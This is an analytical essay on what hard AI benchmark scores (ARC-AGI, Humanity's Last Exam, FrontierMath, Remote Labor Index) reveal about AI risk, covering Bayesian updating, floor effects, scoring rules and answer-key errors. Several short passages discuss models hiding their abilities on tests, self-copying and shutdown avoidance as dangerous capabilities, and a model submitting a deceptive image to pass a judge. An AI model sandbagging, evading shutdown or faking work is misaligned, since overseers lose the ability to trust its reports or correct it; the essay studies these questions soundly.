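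Even then, "unsolved" is a crude description. Someone told only that ARC-AGI-3 remained unsolved in July 2026 might lower their estimate of near-term danger, while someone also told that GPT-5.6 Sol had just scored eighteen times as high as a model three months older might reasonably raise theirs. Under what philosophers call the principle of total evidence, people should use the most specific description of what happened, even if a vaguer one is also true. A single low score is therefore not enough when earlier scores are available.

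Collecting more failures may not help much either. Five independent failures on tests like test B would lower the probability from 30% to 24%, and tests are rarely independent. If models fail five sets of puzzles because they can't plan far enough ahead, the last four failures mostly repeat the evidence from the first. A sceptic who picks those five out of a hundred tests, without mentioning the ninety-five that models passed, has even weaker evidence.

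### Saying beforehand what a result would mean

Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in 1631 how their accusers reasoned. They considered a woman guilty if she had led a wicked life, but also if she had led a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. They took both fear and a lack of fear in prison as proof of guilt. Yudkowsky uses the case to explain why scientists should write down their predictions in advance. Spee heard both halves of the accusers' argument because he attended enough trials, while someone watching a single trial would have heard only one.

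People who comment on benchmarks may also question only one of the two possible results. A sceptic can dismiss a pass by saying the model memorised the answers, yet conclude from a failure that it lacks intelligence. Both remarks could be right, but anyone who would dismiss a pass should explain, before the result is known, why a failure would count. In practice, that means estimating how often dangerous systems would pass the test and how often harmless ones would.

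Whether a failure is still evidence of safety depends on why someone dismisses a pass. Suppose memorisation lets 40% of the models that would otherwise fail test A pass it, whether or not danger is near. Failures become rarer in both groups by the same proportion, so their likelihood ratio stays at 0.33. A pass becomes weaker evidence, raising the probability that danger is near to 33% instead of 36%. A sceptic who worries about memorisation can therefore discount passes and still treat failures as significant. Someone who dismisses a pass because the test has nothing to do with real intelligence or danger can't do this. On that view the test is like test B, and a failure is no stronger evidence than a pass.

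Bouchard met part of this demand in 2025 by saying, before any model had solved ARC-AGI-2, that solving it would not prove that AGI had arrived. But she used its leaderboard to measure progress towards AGI, so the later rise in scores must be evidence that AGI is nearer. If she started at 0.1%, which is higher than her own estimate for the next seven years, a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise her estimate only to 0.4%. She could therefore update properly on the evidence and still disagree sharply with people who started at 30%.

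People who worry about AI have to meet the same standard. In February 1942, Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, testified in favour of treating Japanese Americans as a threat. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that they were waiting to strike together. Worried observers make the same mistake if they take every high score as a warning and every low score as proof that the model is hiding its abilities.

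Some of the readers who discussed Yudkowsky's post noted that a low score can still be a reason to suspect hidden abilities. Suppose the 30% probability of danger consists of 25% for systems that show their abilities and 5% for systems that hide them. Dangerous models fail the test 10% of the time if they show their abilities and every time if they hide them, while safe models fail 30% of the time. After a failure, the probability of hidden danger rises from 5% to about 18%, so it makes sense to check whether the model was trying. But the total probability of danger still falls, from 30% to 26%.

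Forecasters have looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds in ways they could agree on beforehand. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three forecasters with outstanding records. They produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk, then measured how informative each question was. Questions can differ in this way because conservation of expected evidence requires the upward and downward shifts to cancel out on average, but doesn't determine their size. Of the three invented tests, test A moves the probability up or down by an average of 8.4 percentage points, test C by 6.3 and test B by only 1.7.

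*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. One of the project's strongest questions was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but would change their views after a real demonstration of such abilities. The concerned group would worry less if the answer was no, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Both groups said in advance how the answer would change their views, and the question was about the dangerous abilities themselves.

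The two groups generally found different questions informative. The concerned group's most important questions tended to be about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were more often about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. The two sides could disagree about a benchmark in the same way, with one treating it as test A and the other as test B. If both wrote down their estimates before the first ARC-AGI-4 scores came out, they would at least know whether they disagreed about the test or about how likely danger was to begin with.

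## What does a score near zero measure?

A score near zero shows that a test is too hard for a model, but not by how much. Seven-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds would both score close to zero on a university exam in quantum mechanics, and the results wouldn't show which group had learned more physics. Researchers call this loss of information a floor effect. Because of it, o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't show that dangerous AI was far away.

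### The flat end of the curve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S, to relate a model's ability to its score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The curve's steepness, a, is higher when the tasks are closer in difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On their scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models were gaining about 0.55 a year.

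Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 4 and a steepness of 5, both invented figures, and the best model starts at 2.10 and improves at that yearly rate:

| Year | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 0.007% |
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 3.20 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.75 | 22% |
| 4 | 4.30 | 82% |
| 5 | 4.85 | 99% |

Capability rises by the same amount every year, but the score hardly moves for two years and then climbs 80 points in the next two. ARC-AGI-2 tests models on 120 tasks, so each task is worth about 0.8%. On a test of that size, the models in the first two rows would usually score exactly zero.

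The slope of the curve at a score s is a × s × (1 − s), which is 0.25a at 50% and about 0.01a at 1%. A small gain in capability therefore moves the score about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%.

Turning the formula around gives the distance that sceptics want to know:

C = D + (1/a) × ln(s / (1 − s))

A model that scores 1.8% is 4/a units below the benchmark's difficulty, where a is the benchmark's steepness. If the steepness is 5, the gap is 0.8 units, or about a year and a half of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. If it is 2, the gap is 2 units, or more than three and a half years. Nobody can estimate the steepness or difficulty of a new hard test precisely until some models score in the middle. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If they did, anyone forecasting from those estimates would expect models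 to solve the tests later than they will.

A score of exactly zero sets only an upper limit on capability. A model that fails all 120 tasks probably has a true success rate below about 2.5%, which places its capability at least 3.7/a below the difficulty of the test, but it could be any distance below that. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, the OpenAI models that Bouchard listed with scores of zero on ARC-AGI-2 include GPT-4 and o3-mini, which Ho and colleagues place 0.69 units apart, more than a year of progress. All the models he listed were below the range of the test, so their identical scores don't show that progress had stopped.

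Sceptics can fairly object that the curve treats capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. Models could therefore improve at most things for years while still scoring near zero on a test that requires the one ability they lack. A row of zeros is consistent with both this explanation and the table above, so more zeros won't help us tell which is right.

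Even the differences between low scores can be meaningless. Chollet and colleagues generally disregard ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5%, since a model can solve a few tasks through crude rules or accidental matches. In May 2025, a brute-force search program from 2020 scored 1.6%, while OpenAI's o1-pro scored 0.9% and o3 scored 3%. These gaps came to one or two tasks, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had separated the three clearly, with 17% for the search program, 23% for o1-pro and 53% for o3. So neither Bouchard nor the reader who replied by counting more than two doublings between 0.8% and 4% had a trend to work with.

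### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that the screening models failed, so even much stronger models would have scored badly at launch if the organisers had screened with them. Phan and colleagues also warned against reading much into small changes near zero. A model's answers vary between attempts, so it will sometimes solve a question it failed during screening without having improved.

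Designers still select questions this way, though some are less strict. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics test that accepts a question only if at most three of five current models can answer it, so the models' average score at screening cannot exceed 60%, however good they are. Contributors also have to avoid questions that a model would fail only because it misread a symbol or had not yet learned the source material, so wrong answers should at least come from errors in the mathematics.

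ARC-AGI-2's designers studied what AI reasoning systems did badly and wrote new tasks around those weaknesses, though they did not require every model to fail every task. In an online debate with Bouchard in April 2025, a critic called such benchmarks "adversarially selected" and said that people could learn very little from a lack of progress within weeks of release. Bouchard replied that the selection and timing shouldn't matter, because a system that generalised well would cope with new puzzles whenever they appeared, and needing special training for them was a sign that a model couldn't generalise. The critic accepted the scores as weak evidence that the models couldn't generalise, but thought that anyone who had used them already knew they were much better at some things than at others.

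Bouchard's reply supports the claim that the models of 2025 weren't general, but it doesn't help predict when general AI will arrive, because benchmark designers who look for weaknesses will find some whether it is one year away or ten.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

On ARC-AGI-3, a model can complete a level and still earn almost nothing for it. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for interactive games, gives the official formula for a completed level:

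level score = min(1.15, (h / m)²)

Here m is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline for that level. An unfinished level scores zero. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the ratio is 10% and the squared score is 1%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. *ARC-AGI-3* justifies the squaring by pointing out that a plain ratio would give that model 50%, which would make it harder to distinguish nearly human play from much clumsier play.

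In official tests, the model that needs 100 actions would score zero instead of 1%. Running a leading model through all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops it once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore 4%, and a model that needs more actions than the limit fails the level.

Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. A model that completes the first two levels of every such game, taking three times as many actions as the baseline, scores 2.2% overall. A model that plays one of the 55 games in the official scoring set perfectly and completes no levels in the other 54 scores 1.8%. Almost the same score can therefore reflect a partial grasp of every game or mastery of just one.

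Game replays show how much a low score can leave out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two to copy the target picture, and scored zero. GPT-5.5 was more likely to state the correct rule but tended not to act on it, while Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong rule and pursue it. Another game favours the sceptics, because it shows that some of the few points models earn don't reflect understanding either. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while misinterpreting what a click did, then failed the second.

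ARC Prize also changed its human baseline in April 2026, from the second-best player on each level to the median among players who completed it, as its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. On at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest route, so the old baseline partly measured luck. ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% too, so that one poor level would do less harm to an otherwise strong score. Together, the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores. Leading models all scored below 1% at release, so half a point could double a score.

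### What it means for humans to score 100%

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished every game. All ten participants finished one public game, but only two of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, participants finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to ARC Prize's figures, and the hidden games are harder. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game as efficiently as the median player who completed that level. The median excludes people who gave up on the level, so this is a higher standard than a typical participant's performance.

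The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 also pools results from different people, whereas the 98% that ARC Prize gives for ARC-AGI-1 was the score of one person who attempted all the hidden tasks. Two people had to solve each ARC-AGI-2 task, but if a task had several test grids, anyone who solved one of them counted towards the two. An independent analyst who looked into the figures knew of nobody who had personally scored 100%.

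Estimates of how well individual people do on ARC-AGI-2 depend on which tasks are counted. Chollet and colleagues report that participants solved 62% of the grids they attempted, including many from tasks that were left out of the final test. For the tasks that were kept, they report 66% across all attempts, or 75% if the results are grouped by task. The independent analyst thought that easy training tasks inflated the 75% figure. Judging from a chart in the same paper, an average of about 4.8 out of nine or ten people solved each of the 120 tasks used to rank AI models, which puts the average person at 53% or lower on those tasks.

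These averages may also understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they could earn more by skipping a difficult puzzle for an easier one. When ARC Prize tested the games for ARC-AGI-3 under a similar payment scheme, it discarded the sessions of people who had rushed through in this way.

One forum commenter suggested that if people may pool their answers, the fair comparison is with a panel of AI models. The choice of comparison makes little difference for o3, whose 3% is far below all of these figures, but it will matter once models improve. A model that scored 70% would beat the average participant but still be 30 points behind the human panel.

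### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. It scored 99.9% under a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. The full test cost about $19,000 with the adapter, instead of $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with the adapter.

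The case for using 62.7% is that every company's model is tested under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A common harness is also necessary for measuring progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, so its score should have been compared with Astra's 62.7%.

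The case for accepting the 99.9% score is that the standard harness discards private reasoning the model normally keeps. OpenAI had already made this argument about GPT-5.6 in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. Its models keep that reasoning during training and in its products, so a test that discards it doesn't match how people use them. TNW, though critical, notes that the adapter relies on documented features available to any developer. This distinguishes it from the harnesses researchers had built for particular ARC-AGI-3 games, which contained human ideas about how to play.

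ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard score is better for comparing models, but the adapter score is more relevant to danger, since anyone who wanted a model to carry out a long attack would let it keep its earlier reasoning. A sceptic who cites a failure as evidence of safety should first check that the model failed with its ordinary memory switched on.

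### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam have wrong answers in the official key. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, an online post about the findings, reports that published research directly contradicted the official answer to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, then ran their own check. They estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if they relied on a single reviewer, and with 15.4% across the whole public set.

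Reviewers of the original questions did not have to spend more than five minutes checking an answer. FutureHouse blamed the exam's incentives for the errors. Filtering out questions that models answer correctly can raise the share with wrong official answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions rise from 5% of those submitted to 21% of those kept.

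Physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible, and that others had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue assumes a limit of ten million load cycles, although one million is an equally standard choice.

In the largest review, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Those figures overstate the number of wrong official answers, since some revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. One question with a wrong answer concerned a technique in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often drafts would be accepted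 if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than always, because of tiny differences in how computer chips perform the calculations, but in theory a model always accepts its own draft.

With the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. These gains may be somewhat too large, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find errors and propose corrections, which could have pulled the new answers towards those that models tend to give. Such errors can't explain the very low scores at launch. If 15% of the official answers were wrong, a model that scored 8% would have answered only about 9% of the sound questions correctly.

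Errors in the answer key matter much more near the top of the scale. Even a model that knew everything would lose marks on every question with a wrong official answer. If the experts who disagreed with 15.4% of the answers were right, a perfect model would score about 85%. The best models had reached about 74% by November 2026, which would leave them 11 points from the practical maximum instead of 26. Unless the organisers correct the key, the exam could therefore look unsolved indefinitely. A score well above 85% would be a reason to suspect that a model had memorised wrong official answers.

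## How long have hard benchmarks stayed unsolved?

AI models took about five years to be able to do most of the tasks on some hard benchmarks, and about five months on others. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019 and stayed unsolved until late 2024. On ARC-AGI-3, models' scores rose from almost zero to more than 50% between March and September 2026. A few other tests remain mostly unsolved.

The table gives leading scores at various dates, with the conditions that affect them most. The most recent ARC-AGI scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The latest Humanity's Last Exam score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which labels the score "with tools".

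| Test | Date | Score | Model and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | 17% | Brute-force search program |
| | Late 2024 | 88% | Preview of o3, very heavy computing |
| | June 2026 | 98.5% | Claude Fable 5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | 2.9% | o3 |
| | December 2025 | 37.6% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| | December 2025 | 54% | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness |
| | November 2026 | 95.8% | GPT-6.2 |
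| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | 0.26% | Best score ARC Prize announced at launch |
| | 9 July 2026 | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| | 24 July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
| | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness |
| | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, harness that keeps its reasoning |
| | November 2026 | 100% | GPT-6.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | Best model at launch, no tools |
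| | April 2026 | 56.8% | Claude Mythos Preview, no tools |
| | April 2026 | 64.7% | Claude Mythos Preview, with tools |
| | November 2026 | 74.2% | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Early 2026 | Under 10% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| | June 2026 | About 88% | Claude Fable 5 |
| | September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| | July 2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
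| | November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | 3% | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt per problem |

On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems in the FrontierMath set, Anthropic's models rose from under 10% to about 88% in roughly half a year. I compare models from one company because Claude Opus 4.5 may not have been the best model at mathematics in early 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the scores for the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the September score.

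### Comparing the speeds

The logistic curve allows a fairer comparison of speeds than percentage points do. It places a score s at ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 for a score of 50% and negative for anything lower. Humanity's Last Exam rose 3.5 units in 22 months, from 8% (−2.44) to 74.2% (1.06). ARC-AGI-3 rose about 6.5 units in 161 days, from −5.95 to 0.52, even if only the score under the standard harness counts.

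| Test | Scores compared | Gain in units | Time | Units per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% to 74.2% | 3.5 | 22 months | 0.16 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% | 3.3 | Just over 12 months | 0.27 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2.9% to 95.8% | 6.6 | 19 months | 0.35 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.26% to 62.7% | 6.5 | 161 days | 1.2 |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose nearly eight times as fast as scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The exact starting score makes little difference. Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37% at launch, and starting from that score reduces the gain to 6.1 units.

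Benchmarks with similarly low starting scores had very different waits. ARC-AGI-2 and the Remote Labor Index both started between 2% and 3%. The best system passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 within eight months, while the best on the Remote Labor Index was still below 50% after a year. The ARC-AGI-3 games had the lowest starting score in the table, 0.26% in March 2026, but the shortest wait.

These speeds don't show that models learned to play games eight times as fast as they learned to answer exam questions. The speed at which scores rise depends both on how fast models improve and on how much a given improvement raises the score, and ARC-AGI-3's rules probably make its scores very sensitive to improvement. Because the scoring is squared, a model that goes from using four times as many actions as people to using the same number raises its score on a level from about 6% to 100%. ARC Prize also found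 that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works, so scores can jump as soon as models reach that understanding. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam probably rise more gradually, because learning to solve a chemistry question does little to help a model with a question about an ancient inscription.

### What else changed besides the models

Tools account for some of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al.). The models of January 2025 answered without them, while Claude Fable 5.2 had them. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, both with and without tools. Tools such as web search and code execution raised its score from 56.8% to 64.7%, a gain of 0.33 units, or about a tenth of the total gain since the exam's launch. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model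 appeared to have looked it up on one.

With tools, scores on the exam then barely moved for months. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.6% in September 2026, less than a point above Mythos Preview's score in April. Two months after Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Someone looking at the scores in early September could easily have thought they had reached a natural limit.

Refusals can also lower a score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. An exam with many biology questions can trigger them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in an outside test and refused 9% of the questions. OpenAI's comparison table lists the same model at 63.8% with tools. Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% also comes from a run with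 safeguards on, so it may slightly understate the underlying model's ability.

On ARC-AGI-3, the amount of reasoning a model does can affect its score as much as months of progress. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" effort setting and 62.7% at the maximum. That difference is 2.1 units, more than half of what Humanity's Last Exam gained in 22 months. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was only time to test the model on the games at one effort level, which was not its highest, so the July score of 30.2% may be too low.

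The November score of 100% is probably comparable to Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the score from the harness that preserves a model's reasoning.

Training aimed at a particular kind of puzzle is harder to correct for. ARC Prize (2025) suspected that developers had fitted their models to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. The hidden tasks resembled the public ones closely enough that practising on those helped. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize couldn't say how much this familiarity had raised scores, but it still regarded the improvement as real progress.

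Whether a benchmark counts as unsolved also depends on whose models are tested. In early November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and in October an open model from Meta scored 0.42%. Someone who tested only these models would think that scores on the benchmark's games had hardly changed since March, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%. Inkling 2 Small's weakness at the games did not show on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where it scored 81.7%, close to Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%.

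### Tests that lasted longer

ARC-AGI-1 is the best precedent for a benchmark staying unsolved for a long time. No single system came close to solving it until o3 did in late 2024, although language models had grown enormously in the previous five years and learned to write essays and working programs. The long reasoning of models like o3 finally solved the test, and ARC Prize considers that advance as important as the invention of language models. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out after it, so their short lives don't show how long a test can last when the method for solving it doesn't exist yet. It is reasonable to argue that some current test is waiting for another such advance, but nobody could have used the scores of 2022 to predict when the last one would come.

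Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark's freelance projects as spanning 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, and together worth more than $140,000. In the first few months, the best score rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November table later listed Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On the logistic scale, scores on the index have risen faster than scores on Humanity's Last Exam, though they are still much lower.

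Part of the rise to 15.8% came from better conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for a project. It also added a second AI agent to criticise the work and send it back for revision. Fable 5 costs more to run, so its budget was $150 per project, three times the usual amount. Its work still often fell short in ways a client would notice. When asked to redesign an engagement ring, it did much better than its predecessors but gave the stone crude, rounded prongs.

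This work is also hard to judge, which may partly explain why nobody has made the index easy to train for. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.25%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a misshapen 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to catch the trick. A developer who trained a model to pass an AI judge like this one might only get more convincing fakes.

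The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or try out a real-time game. The length of a project therefore doesn't help predict which ones models will manage next.

Open mathematical problems are harder still. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model scores by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models tested solved none. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample in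 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247.

Those two solutions came from a single attempt at each problem. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once, but the computing cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Mathematicians and AI systems have also been solving the problems outside the test, and by late October Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 as solved. A quarter of the set had been solved in about two months, while the official score stood at 3%. None of the models tested by then could have learned these solutions in training, because their published training cutoffs were in June or earlier. Future models may have been trained on some of them, so a higher score will be harder to interpret.

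The 3% score on this test is roughly the same as the scores on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025 and the Remote Labor Index that October. Progress on this test could resemble progress on either of those benchmarks, or be much slower than on both.

Some visual tests have lagged as well. Chartography asks models to read charts without tools, a skill that office workers use every day. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 71% and 73.4% on it in Anthropic's November comparison. Fable 5.1 had scored 44.8% two months earlier, so this gap may not last long either. Models improved even faster at reading printed sheet music. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 for accuracy on a test using string quartets, up from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

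Scores on biology and medicine benchmarks rose much less than scores on ARC-AGI-3 over the same step from Sol to Astra. ARC-AGI-3 went from 7.8% to 62.7% under the same harness, while GeneBench Pro rose from 32.3% to 37.1%, MedChemBench from 47.4% to 49.3% and LifeSciBench from 59.9% to 60.3%.

### What predicts how long a test will last

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for patterns in 60 text-based benchmarks. They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

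saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap divided by its standard error, which measures how much the gap could vary by chance. The index is 0.37 when the gap equals its standard error and 0.78 when the gap is half its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or higher as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Those with more questions tended to be less saturated, partly because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models. The effect of age was modest, with about 43% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. On its own, this trend was too weak to rule out chance. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only eight benchmarks had private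 questions. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either.

Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI as an example that remained unsaturated despite years of exposure, but newer scores have made that example out of date. Ten entries on ARC Prize's leaderboard now share a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the top five on ARC-AGI-2 are within two points of one another. Expert design may delay saturation but evidently doesn't prevent it.

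The study has two limitations for predicting how long a benchmark will stay unsolved. Its index measures whether the best models score close together, not whether they have solved the test, so five models stuck at 20% could produce a high index. It also measures each test at only one point in time, so a test that saturated in its first year and one that took six years look the same if both are now seven years old. Even so, 45% of the tests more than five years old could still separate the best models, which is evidence against the idea that every benchmark saturates within months.

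That idea seems plausible because the famous examples are a biased sample. A test gets more attention when a model solves it than when scores stay at 35% for two years. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra opens with the tests the model had saturated, including FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, and reports its 37.1% on GeneBench Pro in a table near the end. Akhtar and colleagues had a similar problem, since they took most of their benchmarks from developers' reports or widely cited papers and left out any without good records of recent scores.

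Leaving out unsolved tests makes the average wait for a solution look too short. Suppose ten tests are released on the same day. Five are solved after one year, and the other five are still unsolved after four. Averaging only the solved tests gives a wait of one year, but the average for all ten must be at least two and a half years. The table of scores above has the same problem, because the waits for the Remote Labor Index and the Erdős problems haven't ended yet.

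### What forecasters expected

Designers of hard benchmarks have found it hard to predict how long they will last. In December 2025, when the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 54%, ARC Prize wrote that the main obstacle to higher accuracy on such puzzles was now engineering, not science. That was a good forecast, since scores passed 90% the following summer. ARC Prize also expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether it did, because OpenAI credits Astra to years of research on several stages of training without naming a new method.

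ARC Prize was more clearly wrong about efficiency. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected that a model able to finish a game might still need far more moves than a person. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. In July, Alberto projected that models would nearly saturate the games by the end of 2026. That was also too cautious if the score with preserved reasoning counts, but under the standard harness Astra still missed more than a third of the marks.

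In March 2026, when leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the test's designer, Chollet, still estimated that AGI would arrive in the early 2030s, about four to seven years later. In his view, then, a score near zero was compatible with a fairly short timeline.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. According to TNW, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The organisation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A low score on such a test would be much more directly relevant to short timelines than a failure to solve coloured-grid puzzles.

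## Do the hard tests measure the skills that the main risks require?

The hard tests mostly don't measure the skills that the main risks require. A model could break into a computer network or write effective propaganda without being good at coloured-grid puzzles or questions about hummingbird anatomy. The tests that come closest to measuring dangerous skills are the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require some of the adaptability that an AI system might need to act against human control, and Humanity's Last Exam, which requires specialist knowledge like that needed to design a new biological weapon.

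The makers of these tests did not set out to measure danger. ARC Prize (2025) wanted to encourage progress by drawing attention to basic things that people can do and AI can't, and wrote in January that it was "not trying to measure AI risk with superhuman exam questions". Phan and colleagues did write such questions, but they describe them as structured academic problems rather than open-ended research or creative problem-solving. They also hoped the exam would help policymakers discuss "potential risks", so they evidently thought it had some bearing on danger.

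### The skills behind each risk

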